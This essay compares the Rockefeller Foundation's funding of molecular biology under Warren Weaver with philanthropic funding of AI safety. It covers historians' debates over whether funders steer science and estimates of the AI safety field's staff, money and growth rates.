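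In his reports to the trustees between 1936 and 1938, Weaver judged fields by their scientific prospects, what the foundation could afford and how soon it would see results. Experimental embryology seemed healthy but unready for the new techniques, so he kept its funding small. Nutrition was important, but government agencies and drug companies already paid for it, so he funded only the chemistry of vitamins. He favoured biochemistry, cell physiology and genetics because they had good laboratories, a supply of recruits, a record of success and many questions that nobody had yet studied with physical methods.

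Weaver decided against building up biophysics. He called it an "orphan subject", which able young physicists avoided because they saw little chance of a permanent job in it. Making it a proper field would have meant endowing professorships, building laboratories and recruiting students for years, which the Rockefeller Foundation was unwilling to do in 1938. He recommended biophysics to another, newly created foundation, provided that it had faith and patience.

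Choosing projects this way took a lot of travel and conversation. Weaver needed contacts in eight disciplines, and in his first years he relied on Gregg and outside committees for advice. As he grew more confident, he went looking for applicants himself. The archive catalogue Empire ADC's summary of his 1935 diary lists interviews with scientists, tours of universities and a trip to Europe that took up most of May. The Linda Hall Library, a science library in Missouri, describes him as exceptionally good at judging talent and research proposals, and FreakTakes, a newsletter on the history of research and development, calls him the best scientific philanthropist of all time. He also had help from scientists in the field. According to FreakTakes, Max Delbrück and Salvador Luria recruited young researchers one at a time over many years.

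A manager with this much discretion can also make large mistakes, and few people at the foundation could have caught them. The trustees were mostly laymen who, as Kohler points out, could not tell whether the proposals were the best available. The big government agencies that funded American science after the war relied on peer review, in which other scientists grade each proposal. This gave their directors much less room to pursue their own plans, and it gave applicants some protection from a director's prejudices. Weaver admitted in 1958 to one such prejudice, too much enthusiasm for the parts of biology that could be measured precisely.

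### What the money bought

From 1932 through 1958, the Rockefeller Foundation appropriated $88.3 million for Weaver's whole programme, including agriculture and virus research, which came later. Experimental biology received $48.9 million of this, or about $1.8 million a year. Buildings and endowment took less than 8% of the whole programme's money, compared with 67% in the three years before Weaver arrived.

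As the economy recovered, Weaver looked beyond project grants and again sought to make larger grants to whole departments. Nearly half the money for experimental biology went to what the foundation classed as basic support. By 1959 the foundation had also paid for about 1,400 fellowships and scholarships in the natural sciences and agriculture. It began cutting back its American biology grants around 1951, when government money was plentiful.

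Admirers of the programme usually point to the Nobel Prizes. In the late 1960s the geneticist George Beadle listed 18 laureates from 1954 to 1965 who had worked on some aspect of molecular biology. The Rockefeller Foundation had helped 15 of them (83%), on average more than 19 years before the prize. Weaver, who reported the count in his autobiography, was describing his own programme, and the foundation had funded Beadle's early work, so neither man was a detached observer. Still, the gap is impressively long, and Weaver was evidently backing many of these people well before they were famous.

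The gap between grant and prize matters because a foundation can count laureates among its grantees without having helped them much. The Swiss chemist Leopold Ruzicka received $58,800 from 1938 and won the chemistry prize in 1939, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller's Other Pipeline*. He must have done most of the prizewinning work before the money arrived. A grant made 19 years before the prize could at least have contributed to the discovery.

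Even so, the count does not prove that the grants caused the discoveries, partly because the Rockefeller Foundation funded so much of the subject. CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations*, a short history from a science-policy research centre, calls it the "Main Event in basic biology" before the war. Suppose it had funded 80% (an invented figure) of the scientists capable of winning one of these prizes. It would then have funded about 14 of the 18 laureates even if its money had made no difference to anyone's work. To learn much from the count of 15, a historian would need to know how many equally good scientists the foundation had not funded, and how they did.

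Weaver's eye for talent also makes it hard to judge how much the foundation's grants helped. If he could predict which scientists would succeed, the foundation could have funded many future laureates even if its grants did little to help them. But a young biologist whom it turned down in 1937 had few other places to ask, so its grants may have mattered more than similar grants would today.

Weaver knew all this, and in 1958 he described every research grant as "an experiment without a control". In a 1936 report, he had admitted more bluntly that a considerable part of the money had paid for more research in his chosen fields without changing its nature or quality. He claimed a deeper influence on only a few people, among them the chemist Linus Pauling, the Copenhagen group, and William Astbury, who studied large biological molecules with X-rays.

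These individual cases are better evidence than the laureate count. Delbrück, a physicist who became a biologist, wrote to Weaver in 1967 that he could hardly have made his contributions to biology without the foundation's support from 1937 to the mid-1940s. People may exaggerate when they thank a former patron, but Delbrück was making a specific claim about his own career, which he was best placed to judge. James Watson and Francis Crick, who discovered DNA's structure in 1953, relied on X-ray data from King's College London and on ideas that went back to Pauling and Astbury. The foundation had supported Pauling and Astbury, as well as a group at King's that brought physicists and biologists together.

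Historians still disagree about how central the foundation was. García Deister (2011) reports in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* that Pnina Abir-Am, one of the foundation's critics, accepts that it sped up the turn to molecules but denies that it was directly responsible for molecular biology. The claim about speed seems safer, given the evidence of the grants. Weaver got new instruments into laboratories sooner than they would otherwise have arrived, and he probably kept some important people in the subject. But many biologists already wanted to use physics and chemistry, and government money arrived after the war, so someone else would very likely have funded them.

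### Weaver's programme and Open Philanthropy's

FreakTakes recommends Weaver's method, "true specialization in an extremely young field", to the new donors getting rich from the AI industry, especially the OpenAI Foundation. Open Philanthropy had already done something similar when it took up AI safety in 2015, though it did not claim to be copying Weaver.

Neither programme began with a specialist in charge. Weaver was a mathematician choosing among biologists, and the people who led Open Philanthropy into AI had gained their experience evaluating charities. Both programmes made up for this by seeking expert advice, Weaver from Gregg and the National Research Council, and Karnofsky's team from AI researchers.

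Dewey and Weaver also both scouted in person. Dewey had long discussions with professors and students before he made a grant, and both men tried to interest good scientists in problems they had not planned to work on. Such funding depends heavily on the officer's judgement, and an applicant who never meets the officer may have little chance.

Both patrons funded unproven work, but Open Philanthropy's choice was more speculative. According to FreakTakes, the physicist Leo Szilard was still unsure in 1948 whether molecular biology was too young a field to enter. But Weaver was mostly adding new techniques to sciences that already had university departments and a record of discovery. AI safety in 2015 had two small institutes and few recognised careers, which made it much more like biophysics, a subject that the Rockefeller Foundation had declined to build into a field in 1938. Open Philanthropy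 took on that slow work for AI safety.

FreakTakes estimates that Weaver put about 80% of his division's budget into molecular biology for roughly 20 years, but the foundation's overall spending was less concentrated. Between 1932 and 1959 it appropriated more than $134 million for medicine and public health, nearly three times what it gave to experimental biology. Open Philanthropy's donors similarly gave more to global health than to AI. In both cases, a few people could concentrate on a risky idea because their colleagues were spending more of the money on something safer.

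The grants have less in common. Open Philanthropy's nearest equivalent to a Weaver grant was probably its support for doctoral students, which came to about $36,000 a year for each of the first seven fellows. The grant that launched Russell's centre was also moderate, at about $1.1 million a year, but it paid for a new institution rather than a single planned project. The $30 million grant to OpenAI was far larger. Open Philanthropy's funding ranged from scholarships to the founding of centres, whereas Weaver in the mid-1930s was limited mainly to one type of grant.

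Weaver's grantees were mostly established scientists with university posts. When a three-year grant ended, a biochemist might lose an assistant or a machine, but he kept his salary and his students, and his peers still judged his work by the standards of their discipline. Some of Open Philanthropy's grantees, such as Russell and Bengio, were in the same position. But MIRI's staff worked outside the universities and relied on donors for their living, so losing a grant could end their research.

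Unlike AI safety research, Weaver's programme was also not meant to prevent a catastrophe, and it had no deadline. He warned the trustees in 1934 that people's power over nature had outgrown their ability to manage it, but he was arguing for a broad new science of human beings. Working out the structure of a protein ten years later than he hoped would still have been useful, whereas a way to control a dangerous AI system may come too late if researchers find it ten years after a company has built the system. AI safety researchers will also find it harder to know whether they have succeeded. Weaver could eventually look at a working ultracentrifuge or a model of DNA, even if he could not prove that his grants had produced them. If advanced AI arrives without disaster, the funders of AI safety may not be able to tell whether the research prevented one or the danger was never that great.

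## Whether funders steer scientific content

Warren Weaver wanted to change biology as well as pay for it, and historians have argued since the early 1980s about how far he succeeded. They have sometimes misunderstood one another, because a patron can influence a science in several ways and a historian may have only one in mind.

### Four claims about steering

In rising order of strength, a historian might claim that a patron:

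1. chose people, by supporting some researchers and turning others away;
2. chose problems, so that researchers took up questions they would otherwise have left alone;
3. spread methods, so that laboratories adopted techniques they would not have used, or would have adopted later;
4. changed what counts as an explanation, so that a field came to demand one kind of answer and to reject others it had once accepted.

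The order is only rough. A foundation could buy new centrifuges for every laboratory in the country without influencing which questions biologists study.

Historians can easily show from grant files that a patron chose which people to fund. But any patron with more applicants than money does this, so the claim matters only if the choice made a difference. To show that it did, a historian would need to compare the chosen scientists with equally good ones whom the patron rejected, a comparison that Beadle's count of laureates lacked.

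Showing that a funder changed which problems a scientist studied requires evidence from before the grant, such as earlier papers, first drafts of proposals, and letters in which an officer suggests a change. A scientist who was already studying proteins when the money arrived was not steered towards them, even if the officer liked the work. Influence on methods is easier to trace because scientists describe their techniques in print. If laboratories with foundation money took up isotopes three years before similar laboratories without it, the money probably sped up adoption.

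The claim about explanations is much harder to establish. Suppose embryologists once accepted descriptions of how one tissue affects another, but later accepted only explanations that named the molecules involved. A historian could trace the change through textbooks, referees' reports and appointments, and check whether it began among the patron's grantees. But the new explanations might have won because they were better. For decades, the records may look similar whether the patron backed a good idea early or imposed a doubtful one. *Governing science*, a review of work on how funding and management affect the content of research, found that little is yet known about the effect on knowledge itself, and recommended systematic comparison to establish causes.

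### The 1934 review

Weaver's contemporaries argued about funders steering science while the programme was still new. In December 1933 the trustees set up a committee under Raymond Fosdick to appraise the whole foundation, and the committee asked a panel of outside experts about the work on "vital processes". Mason nominated academic biologists for the panel, and Fosdick made Simon Flexner its chairman. Kohler suggests that Fosdick may have chosen Flexner because he knew that Flexner disliked the foundation's programmes.

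Flexner was a formidable critic of Weaver's plan. The historian Lily Kay, in *Molecules, Cells, and Life*, describes him as pivotal in shaping several of the life sciences in America, through his journal, his seats on foundation boards and his three decades as director of the Rockefeller Institute. Heads of department at the institute chose their own problems. Flexner thought the plan would shut out some areas of research and that grants would tempt scientists into others, whatever their real interests. He suspected that the officers, "captivated by their own notions", had already imposed their ideas on individual laboratories. He thought some projects had won support because they suited the scheme, even though their feasibility was in doubt. He also denied that physical and chemical methods amounted to a programme, since they were general tools that any biologist might use.

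Henry Dakin, who ran a private laboratory in physiological chemistry, wanted "less plan" and "more scientific opportunism". He had seen government and industrial laboratories assign problems to their scientists, and thought this had made research a competition for tangible results, rather like business. William Howell, a retired professor of physiology at Johns Hopkins, also feared for scientists' independence but did not want the foundation to follow fashion. He wanted it to set a few long-range goals and endow a few strong universities to pursue them.

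Flexner and Dakin were mostly warning that Weaver would choose scientists' problems for them. They were well placed to notice if he did, but their letters are better evidence of what they feared than of what had happened. Flexner wrote that he could probably have pointed to projects drawn up to fit the scheme, but he names none in the passages Kohler quotes. He was also defending the way he ran his own institute. The programme was less than two years old, too new for many scientists to have changed direction because of it.

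David Edsall, dean of the Harvard Medical School and a trustee, had supported Weaver's programme from the start and expected physical science to transform medicine within a generation. But he saw no dependable evidence that large sums would bring quick results, and expected knowledge to accumulate slowly over a few decades. He was willing to back promising schemes, even expensive or risky ones, but opposed a comprehensive plan that relied on money alone.

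Fosdick took Edsall's advice over Flexner's. He wrote that he had got very little from the experts' reports, and he considered the dispute between planned and free research settled in 1928, when he reorganised the foundation. In March 1934 he had privately warned Weaver against overselling the programme and funding "bizarre" projects. Now he told the officers to proceed cautiously and keep a healthy scepticism.

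Yet Fosdick's own report contains the best statement of the danger. If a foundation announces an interest in anthropology or astronomy, he wrote, plenty of institutions will "develop a zeal" for it. He thought this gave trustees an enormous responsibility, because even with good intentions they might choose badly. His remedy was judgement and vigilance by the officers. Within a few months, complaints about too much direction had led to the officers having more control. To save money, the trustees abolished the grants that universities could spend as they wished and trimmed fellowships outside the favoured programmes.

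The Depression makes it harder to tell whether funders steered scientists or supported moves they already wanted to make. Kohler notes that some physical scientists turned to biology and psychology for problems that might restore their prestige and keep their research going. A physicist who took a Rockefeller grant for biological work in 1934 may already have been looking for a way into biology.

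### What the historians disagree about

Kohler's strongest evidence concerns the scientists Weaver funded. Very few of Weaver's grants in biochemistry and biophysics went to conventional academic biochemists, and the older leaders of American biochemistry were conspicuously absent. Most went to chemists, physicists, physiologists, mathematicians and biologists, because Weaver thought outsiders were doing the most promising work in the subject. By the late 1930s there was a new generation of biochemists who knew how to use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge, many of whom had come through the Rockefeller programme. In *Partners in Science* (1991), Kohler went further and argued that Weaver cared less about solving particular problems than about helping scientists who worked across disciplines.

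In 1982 the historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged the usual view that the Rockefeller Foundation had been central to the rise of molecular biology. According to García Deister's reconstruction of the debate, Abir-Am saw the programme as a transfer of technology, in which the foundation funded carefully chosen scientists, often good administrators, to apply physicists' tools to biological problems. Abir-Am called this the colonisation of biology by physics, and thought its contribution to the new discipline was more apparent than real.

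Much of this dispute depends on what "molecular biology" means. If the term means a way of doing biology, the foundation was involved from the beginning. But Abir-Am was writing about a discipline, with its own institutions and professional identity, and those came later. *Institutionalizing molecular biology in post-war Europe* dates the field's emergence as a social reality to around 1960, when Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland created their first institutes for it. By then the foundation had been cutting back its American biology grants for almost ten years. So Kohler can be right that Weaver changed how some biochemists worked even if, as Abir-Am argues, he did not found the discipline. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* cites them together for the view that Weaver set out to encourage research across disciplines.

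Four historians replied to Abir-Am in 1984. Robert Olby discussed Weaver's support for Pauling and Astbury, which is mainly a question about people. Ditta Bartels asked whether the funding policy had succeeded or failed. A policy can succeed without steering scientists if they already wanted to do the work.

John Fuerst and Edward Yoxen disagreed with Abir-Am more deeply. Fuerst argued that physics gave molecular biologists techniques and also defined which problems they would study. Yoxen thought the foundation organised its grants around measurable phenomena common to all living things, partly to alter the standards of explanation in biology, so that a problem described in terms of molecules would need an answer in terms of molecules. Abir-Am replied that both had wrongly assumed that the officers' philosophy, which she considered a slightly old-fashioned positivism, had become funding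 policy.

The table shows where each historian stands on the four claims.

| Historian | People | Problems | Methods | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohler | Weaver's main concern | Mostly broad areas | Yes | Not claimed |
| Abir-Am | Yes | Seems to accept | The main effect | No |
| Fuerst | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through the choice of problems |
| Yoxen | Yes | Yes | Not central | Yes |
| García Deister | Not disputed | No | The main effect | Only through methods |

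Nobody denies that Weaver chose people, and hardly anyone denies that he helped to spread techniques. The real disagreements are over problems and explanations.

The foundation tried to choose problems. From 1933 a project had to fit the programme as well as be interesting to win support. García Deister doubts that the important problems arose this way, and tests the idea on one of the field's most famous results, the operon. This model of how a bacterium switches a group of genes on and off was published in 1961 by François Jacob and Jacques Monod, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris. The genes let the bacterium use the sugar lactose. When there is no lactose, a protein attaches to the DNA and blocks the genes. Lactose lifts the block by binding to the protein. Historians often present the operon as the answer to one of the fundamental problems the foundation had set out to solve.

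Jacob and Monod came to gene regulation from different problems. Jacob worked on viruses that lie dormant in bacteria, and Monod studied how bacteria make enzymes in response to their food. They compared notes in the corridors of the institute and gradually realised that they might be looking at the same thing. Jacob lectured on the analogy in 1958. Pauling had not included gene regulation among the great problems of biology that he listed for the foundation in 1945. In the mid-1950s, the foundation gave Monod's department mostly equipment.

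This is persuasive about gene regulation, but it is a single case, from Paris, when the foundation mattered less than it had in the 1930s. A patron could also choose a broad area, such as proteins over ecology, and leave the scientists to find the exact question. Even in choosing proteins, the foundation was partly following its grantees. Pauling's 1945 application, which Beadle also signed, proposed 15 years of research costing $6 million, and García Deister reports that proteins then took a central place in the foundation's programme. But the foundation had been paying for protein research, including Pauling's and Astbury's, since the 1930s, so it is hard to say whose idea the focus on proteins was by 1945.

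Yoxen's claim about explanations fits some of Weaver's rhetoric, but Weaver's early plans count against it. His first proposal, in 1932, included colloid chemistry, which many biologists then used to explain the special properties of living matter. Researchers in the molecular tradition of the 1930s largely displaced that approach, and Olby (1990) points out in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology* that they did so using techniques biophysicists had themselves developed. Weaver had therefore been willing to fund the explanation that lost. Mason cut colloid chemistry along with other parts of the program, which Kohler treats as a matter of economy and focus. The foundation also supported work on the radiation that dividing cells supposedly give off, but its money was not enough to get this doubtful result accepted, and biologists had abandoned the claim by the end of the decade.

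Still, Weaver may have unintentionally changed how biologists explained things. A biologist with an ultracentrifuge can separate and compare large molecules, and after a few years an account that leaves out those molecules may look incomplete. If so, Weaver steered the content of biology through the methods he funded. This is close to García Deister's position and seems the most defensible version of Yoxen's.

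### Social control

Kay (1993) argued in *The Molecular Vision of Life* that molecular biology did not develop at random, and that the Rockefeller officers and the biologists at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) shared a hope of using biology for social control. In her view, the foundation did not need to bribe or persuade the scientists, because both groups came from the same culture and wanted much the same things.

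Kay's thesis is therefore hard to place on the list of four claims, because it involves an ambitious claim about the purposes of molecular biology but a fairly modest one about the influence of funding. If the scientists already agreed with their patron, the patron only had to choose the right people. The grants would have increased the amount of research that both wanted without changing anyone's mind.

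A reviewer of the book was unconvinced. When Kay complained that he had taken her to be alleging a conspiracy, he replied in Caltech's *Letters* that she was then describing a kind of historical determinism, and that "scientists don't think that way". This is a weak rebuttal, since people seldom notice the assumptions they share with everyone around them. Kay's critics have a better argument in how Weaver used the language of control. He made his grandest promises in 1934, to anxious trustees, and talked less about usefulness as they relaxed. But his ambition to understand people never quite disappeared. The Rockefeller Archive Center quotes him asking in 1950 why people seemed to know so much more about atoms than about men.

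Historians of the social sciences had a similar argument about the Laura Spelman Rockefeller fund and its director, Beardsley Ruml. Donald Fisher, in articles from 1980 on, linked Rockefeller money to the reproduction of a conservative ideology. Martin Bulmer, according to *Bulmer and the Historical Sensibility*, thought the fund's aims were mainly scientific and centered on better research. The two could agree on which grants the fund had made and still disagree about why. An officer who wants more surveys and statistics may only want better sociology, but he may also end up with sociologists who ask fewer uncomfortable questions about the ownership of property. To find out whether that happened, a historian would need to know what the sociologists were studying before the grants and what they stopped studying afterwards, because evidence about the officer's motives would not settle it.

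### Open Philanthropy's requests for proposals

A request for proposals is a public invitation to apply for money, with a description of the work the funder wants. Strangers can apply, whereas Weaver increasingly sought out scientists himself. The funder can still decide a good deal through the wording. If it asks for any good work on AI safety, it is mainly choosing people. If it lists research areas, it is also choosing problems, and if it requires everyone to use the same software or test models, it is spreading a method.

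Coefficient Giving is probably choosing people more than research problems in Project Tailwind, its 2026 call for founders. A funder looking for founders mainly has to judge the applicants, and can leave much of the research agenda to those it picks.

Open Philanthropy's doctoral fellowship clearly selected people, and there is some evidence that the organisation also influenced which problems researchers worked on. Dewey's long discussions with professors gave his staff a chance to shape proposals, and Amodei's plan for a new group of scientists shows that a funder can help bring about a proposal just by being curious. Influence also went in the other direction, since conversations about open technical problems had eased Karnofsky's doubts about the cause.

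There is less evidence about methods. The nearest equivalent of an ultracentrifuge in AI safety would be a shared set of tests, software for examining a model's internal workings, or a large allowance of computing time. A funder that paid for one of these might influence more research than it could by listing topics, since people who had never applied for its grants could use the tool. One could measure the effect by comparing how soon funded and unfunded groups adopted it.

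Explanations would change if researchers came to accept different reasons for thinking a system safe. One researcher might want a mathematical proof, another might settle for good behaviour across thousands of tests, and a third might insist on understanding the computations that produced the behaviour. If a funder paid only for tests, and researchers gradually stopped asking for anything more, that would be steering in Yoxen's sense. It would be very hard to show that Open Philanthropy had caused such a change, partly because AI companies build the systems and have their own views about what counts as safe enough.

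### Did researchers follow the money?

Fosdick would have recognised the zeal of the applicants to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant round. But the awards came less than six months after Musk's gift was announced. Hardly anyone can retrain in a new subject in that time, so many of the applicants must already have had relevant ideas or described existing projects in new words. Such relabelling can make it look as if funders have steered research that hasn't changed. To detect it, someone would have to ignore the titles and introductions and compare the experiments and proofs.

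The best data would be a list of every applicant to a funding call, funded or not, with their reviewers' scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder lists some research areas and gives grants to half of the 100 applicants who score near the cutoff. Before the call, 20% of each group's papers were about the listed areas. Three years later, the share is 60% for those who got grants and 50% for those who did not.

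The grants themselves seem to account for about 10 points of the grantees' 40-percentage-point rise, since the near misses moved almost as far. A funder that looked only at its grantees might take credit for all 40. But the call may have influenced the near misses too. They spent weeks writing proposals on the listed topics, and some will have hoped to succeed in a later round. So the study also needs similar researchers who never applied. If their share rose from 20% to 35%, the call and the grants together might explain up to 25 points of the grantees' rise, and general interest in the subject the other 15. Even 25 may be too high, because applicants are probably keener on the topic to begin with.

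Publication dates would help show whether the funder followed a trend or started one. If papers in a listed area had already been multiplying for several years before the call, the funder was probably responding to them. If they began only afterwards, and mostly among applicants, the funder probably started the trend. Early drafts of the call and a record of whom the staff consulted would also help, because the same published list could have come from a few grantees or from the staff alone.

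Funders and researchers have probably influenced each other in AI safety, as they seem to have done in molecular biology. A few researchers were worried about advanced AI before Open Philanthropy had any money to offer them, and the funder took many of its ideas from them. Its funding could then make it practical to work on those ideas for people who found them interesting but not worth risking a career on. According to *A report on scientific branch creation*, scientists who moved into molecular biology in the mid-1940s still considered it a gamble, more than ten years after Weaver began paying for it. People are unlikely to take such a gamble only for a three-year grant, though they may need the grant to afford it.

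## Speed and scale of growth

AI safety has taken in money faster than molecular biology, bioethics, law and economics or geriatrics ever did. It is less clear whether it has outgrown them in other ways. A field's size can also be measured by its people, publications or institutions (research centres, required courses, government offices), and the ranking of fields depends on which measure is used.

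Bioethics spread quickly, although its patrons spent far less than the Hartford Foundation spent on geriatrics. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% required one in medical ethics or bioethics, according to figures that Muehlhauser takes from a 2013 history by Baker. Bioethics may well rank first among the older fields in required teaching. Hospital ethics committees spread even faster. In a 1983 survey of larger hospitals, 4.3% had one, and two years later 60% of hospitals did.

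Publication counts are the least reliable measure, because they depend on how work is labeled. Molecular biology had no name until 1938, so a search for the term would find nothing from the first five years of Rockefeller grants. For AI companies, secrecy also distorts the counts. *How much of AI labs research is safety* attempted to measure safety's share of their published work, and drew the objection that the companies do not publish most of their research on more capable language models. If a company has 900 capabilities researchers who publish 30 papers and 100 safety researchers who also publish 30, safety makes up half its papers but only a tenth of its researchers.

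### Counting the people

In September 2025, AI safety organisations had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. There were about 70 technical organisations and 45 others. Nobody appears to have repeated the count for 2026.

The count comes from searching for organisations, looking at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and research, and making an informed guess at how many staff worked on safety. It covers only organisations known for AI safety, so it leaves out many academics who work on the subject under another name, and probably several Chinese institutes. Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley is listed with 10 people, while a member of the centre put its technical staff at about 18. Other errors inflate the count. A Cambridge centre is listed with 25 people, although perhaps a quarter of its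 work concerns advanced AI, and one organisation is listed twice.

Estimates of the field's size in 2022 and 2023 were around 400 people, one with a 90% range of 200 to 1,000. A looser definition gives a much larger number. *What do I mean by AI Safety?* quotes an estimate of "a few thousand people" who focus on the most important risks from AI as capable as humans.

The largest known disagreement between counts is over company staff. The 2025 count gives Anthropic 40 people, Google DeepMind 40 and OpenAI 25. In March 2026 Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm in London, searched public profiles and found 373 safety staff at those three companies and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Glass.ai counted broadly, including temporary fellows and people paid for reporting bugs. Anthropic still said that its figure of 119 for the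 company was materially too low, but declined to give its own.

Replacing the 105 people counted at companies with the Glass.ai figure of 373 raises the total from 1,100 to 1,368, an increase of about a quarter. Leaving the companies out gives about 1,000. This choice affects the total much less than whether to count academics who never call their work AI safety.

Either way, the rest of the AI workforce is far larger. The 373 were about 3% of the more than 11,000 people at the four companies. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, found about 1.6 million American job postings for AI development between 2010 and early 2026. Postings don't correspond exactly to workers, because employers advertise some jobs repeatedly.

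### Counting the money

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate by the Centre for Effective Altruism that spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017. The best recent figures from a single funder are in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The funder committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

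Manifund, a small funder that runs an open platform for grants, lists 13 funders across the field in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The bulletin's figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals combine published grants with best guesses and count some money twice, as when one listed funder gives to another. They also leave out most of what governments and AI companies spend on safety.

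The 2026 total is much less certain than the 2025 total. It includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had published no list of its AI grants by November, $200 million based on a target that the adviser Longview Philanthropy has since removed from its website, and up to $100 million from Macroscopic, a Swiss funder that also gives to animal welfare. Without these three, about $1.3 billion remains, more than twice the 2025 total.

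The amount committed in a year also differs from the amount spent that year. Coefficient Giving recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. A tally by grant date puts all of this money in 2026, although much of the work will happen later.

### Doubling times

A field that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles after *T* years, where (1 + *g*)^*T* = 2. Taking logarithms gives

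*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*).

An exponential curve fitted to the technical head count from 2010 to 2025 grows at 21% a year, doubling about every 3.6 years.

The number of technical AI safety staff doubled from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, an average growth rate of 26% a year. The whole field grew from 400 to 1,100 people over the same period, an average of 40% a year. At that rate, it doubles in about two years.

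The curve makes growth look too slow because it inflates the early numbers. It assumes that every organisation has had its present staff since it was founded, so it shows Google DeepMind with 30 technical safety researchers in 2010, when it surely had far fewer. Comparing the totals probably makes growth look too fast, because the later search found organisations that the earlier one had missed. For technical researchers, the two results are close enough that a doubling time of three to four years seems reasonable. Growth in policy is much less certain, since the totals imply 71% a year and a fitted line implies about 30%.

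Money has grown much faster, from $9 million in 2017 to $566 million in 2025. It grew by an average of about 68% a year, doubling every 16 months. If the 2026 forecast is right, the latest doubling took about seven months.

Philanthropic giving per person in the field is expected to rise from roughly $515,000 in 2025 to about $1.2 million in 2026, assuming the number of people grows by 40%. Multi-year grants and the cost of research account for some of the rise. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to budget for more computing and higher salaries. Redwood had about 10 staff in the 2025 count, so its new grant must pay for much besides those staff.

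### The older fields in today's money

The table converts each historical total into 2025 dollars using the US consumer price index, which averaged about 322 that year. Each price factor is 322 divided by the index near the middle of the period. For example, the Rockefeller total for experimental biology becomes $48.9 million × 322/18.0, or about $875 million. The last two columns give the first journal and the first substantial government support, with the years since the first major grant in brackets.

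| Field and period | Dollars at the time | Price factor | 2025 dollars | Average per year | First journal | Government support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology, 1932–58 | $48.9m | 17.9 | $875m | $32m | 1959 (26) | Plentiful by 1951 (18) |
| Bioethics, 1968–79 | $10–20m | 6.5 | $65–130m | $5–11m | 1971 (2) | 1974 commission (5) |
| Law and economics, 1985–89 | At least $4.45m | 2.83 | $12.6m | $2.5m | 1958, before Olin | None comparable |
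| Geriatrics, 1983–2012 | $451m | 2.0 | $900m | $30m | Before Hartford | 1974, before Hartford |
| AI safety, 2025 only | $566m | 1 | $566m | $566m | None dominant | 2023 institutes (8) |

The conversions to today's dollars are rough because they depend on when the money was spent. Rockefeller's total would be $1.2 billion if it had spent all its money in 1933 and $545 million if it had spent it all in 1958. The law and economics figure covers only five years of a longer history. But adjusting for these problems would not eliminate AI safety's lead. Donors gave AI safety about 17 times as much in 2025 as molecular biology received in an average year, and the $1.85 billion expected for AI safety in 2026 is slightly more than the Rockefeller and Hartford totals combined.

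Even after adjusting for inflation, the same amount of money bought more in some fields than in others. One of Weaver's typical grants, worth about $161,000 a year in today's money, could change the work of a whole laboratory because a university already paid its other costs. An AI safety grant often has to cover salaries, rent and computing. Law professors needed no laboratories, which helps explain how a few million dollars could matter to the field of law and economics.

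A patron's money also matters more when science has little other funding, and the molecular biology programme was larger relative to government research spending. Weaver's division had roughly $2 million a year in the early 1930s, when the American government spent only some tens of millions on research, so its budget equalled several per cent of public science spending. Industry spent far more than either. The American government now spends well over $100 billion a year on research and development, so even $1.85 billion is less than 2% of that.

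The comparison changes again when each field's funding is measured against spending on the activity it studies. The National Institutes of Health alone had a budget of more than $1 billion a year throughout the period in the table, so bioethics received less than 0.2% as much as American medical research. Technology companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI in 2026, which puts AI safety funding somewhere below 1% of that investment. By this measure, AI safety is probably better funded than bioethics was. But many safety researchers need to run large AI systems, at a cost that depends on what the companies are building, whereas a philosopher could write rules for experiments on patients without needing expensive facilities.

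Bioethics built institutions faster than AI safety did, despite a small budget. It had a journal two years after its first major grant and a government commission after five. The first government institutes for AI safety, in Britain and the United States, came after eight years, and the field has no journal with the standing that the *Hastings Center Report* soon had in bioethics. The lack of such a journal may not mean much, because machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and safety researchers have done the same or put their work online.

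Professorships are harder to compare, because patrons often backed people who already held them. A 2016 grant launched Russell's centre at Berkeley and gave AI safety a base at a leading university within two years of Musk's gift, but Berkeley had already employed Russell for decades. In bioethics, the Kennedy Foundation in 1973 funded what Muehlhauser's sources call the first full medical-school programme in medical ethics, at the University of Wisconsin. That was four years after the Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute, opened with Rockefeller money. In law and economics, Aaron Director's post at Chicago was among the first things a patron funded.

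### Patronage or the rise of AI

AI safety's rapid growth has two obvious explanations. One is that rich donors decided to build the field. The other is that AI became powerful, famous and frightening, so people would have started to study its dangers whoever funded the work.

The timing partly supports the second explanation. Open Philanthropy was making large grants by 2016, but the head count rose slowly until about 2020. Of the technical organisations in the 2025 count, 16 were founded before 2021, 23 in 2021 or 2022, and 30 in 2023 or later. The list probably exaggerates the increase, because it records only three closures and must be missing some early groups that failed. Even so, an increase this large is hard to attribute to a donor that had already been active for five years.

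The surge in new AI safety organisations began before ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention in November 2022. Nearly as many opened in the two years before its release as in the nearly three years after. Language models had already impressed specialists by then, and donors in effective altruism had money for anyone who wanted to work on AI safety. Philanthropy may have mattered most at this stage, when researchers foresaw the problem but few governments or companies would pay them to work on it.

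Coefficient Giving's total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. If its AI funding had grown only at that rate, it would have risen from $168 million to about $252 million, but it reached $351 million. So a little under half of the $183 million increase matches the growth of the whole organisation, and the rest reflects a shift towards AI. This split is rough, since AI grants helped to push up the total, but it suggests that much of the increase came from the funder having more to give.

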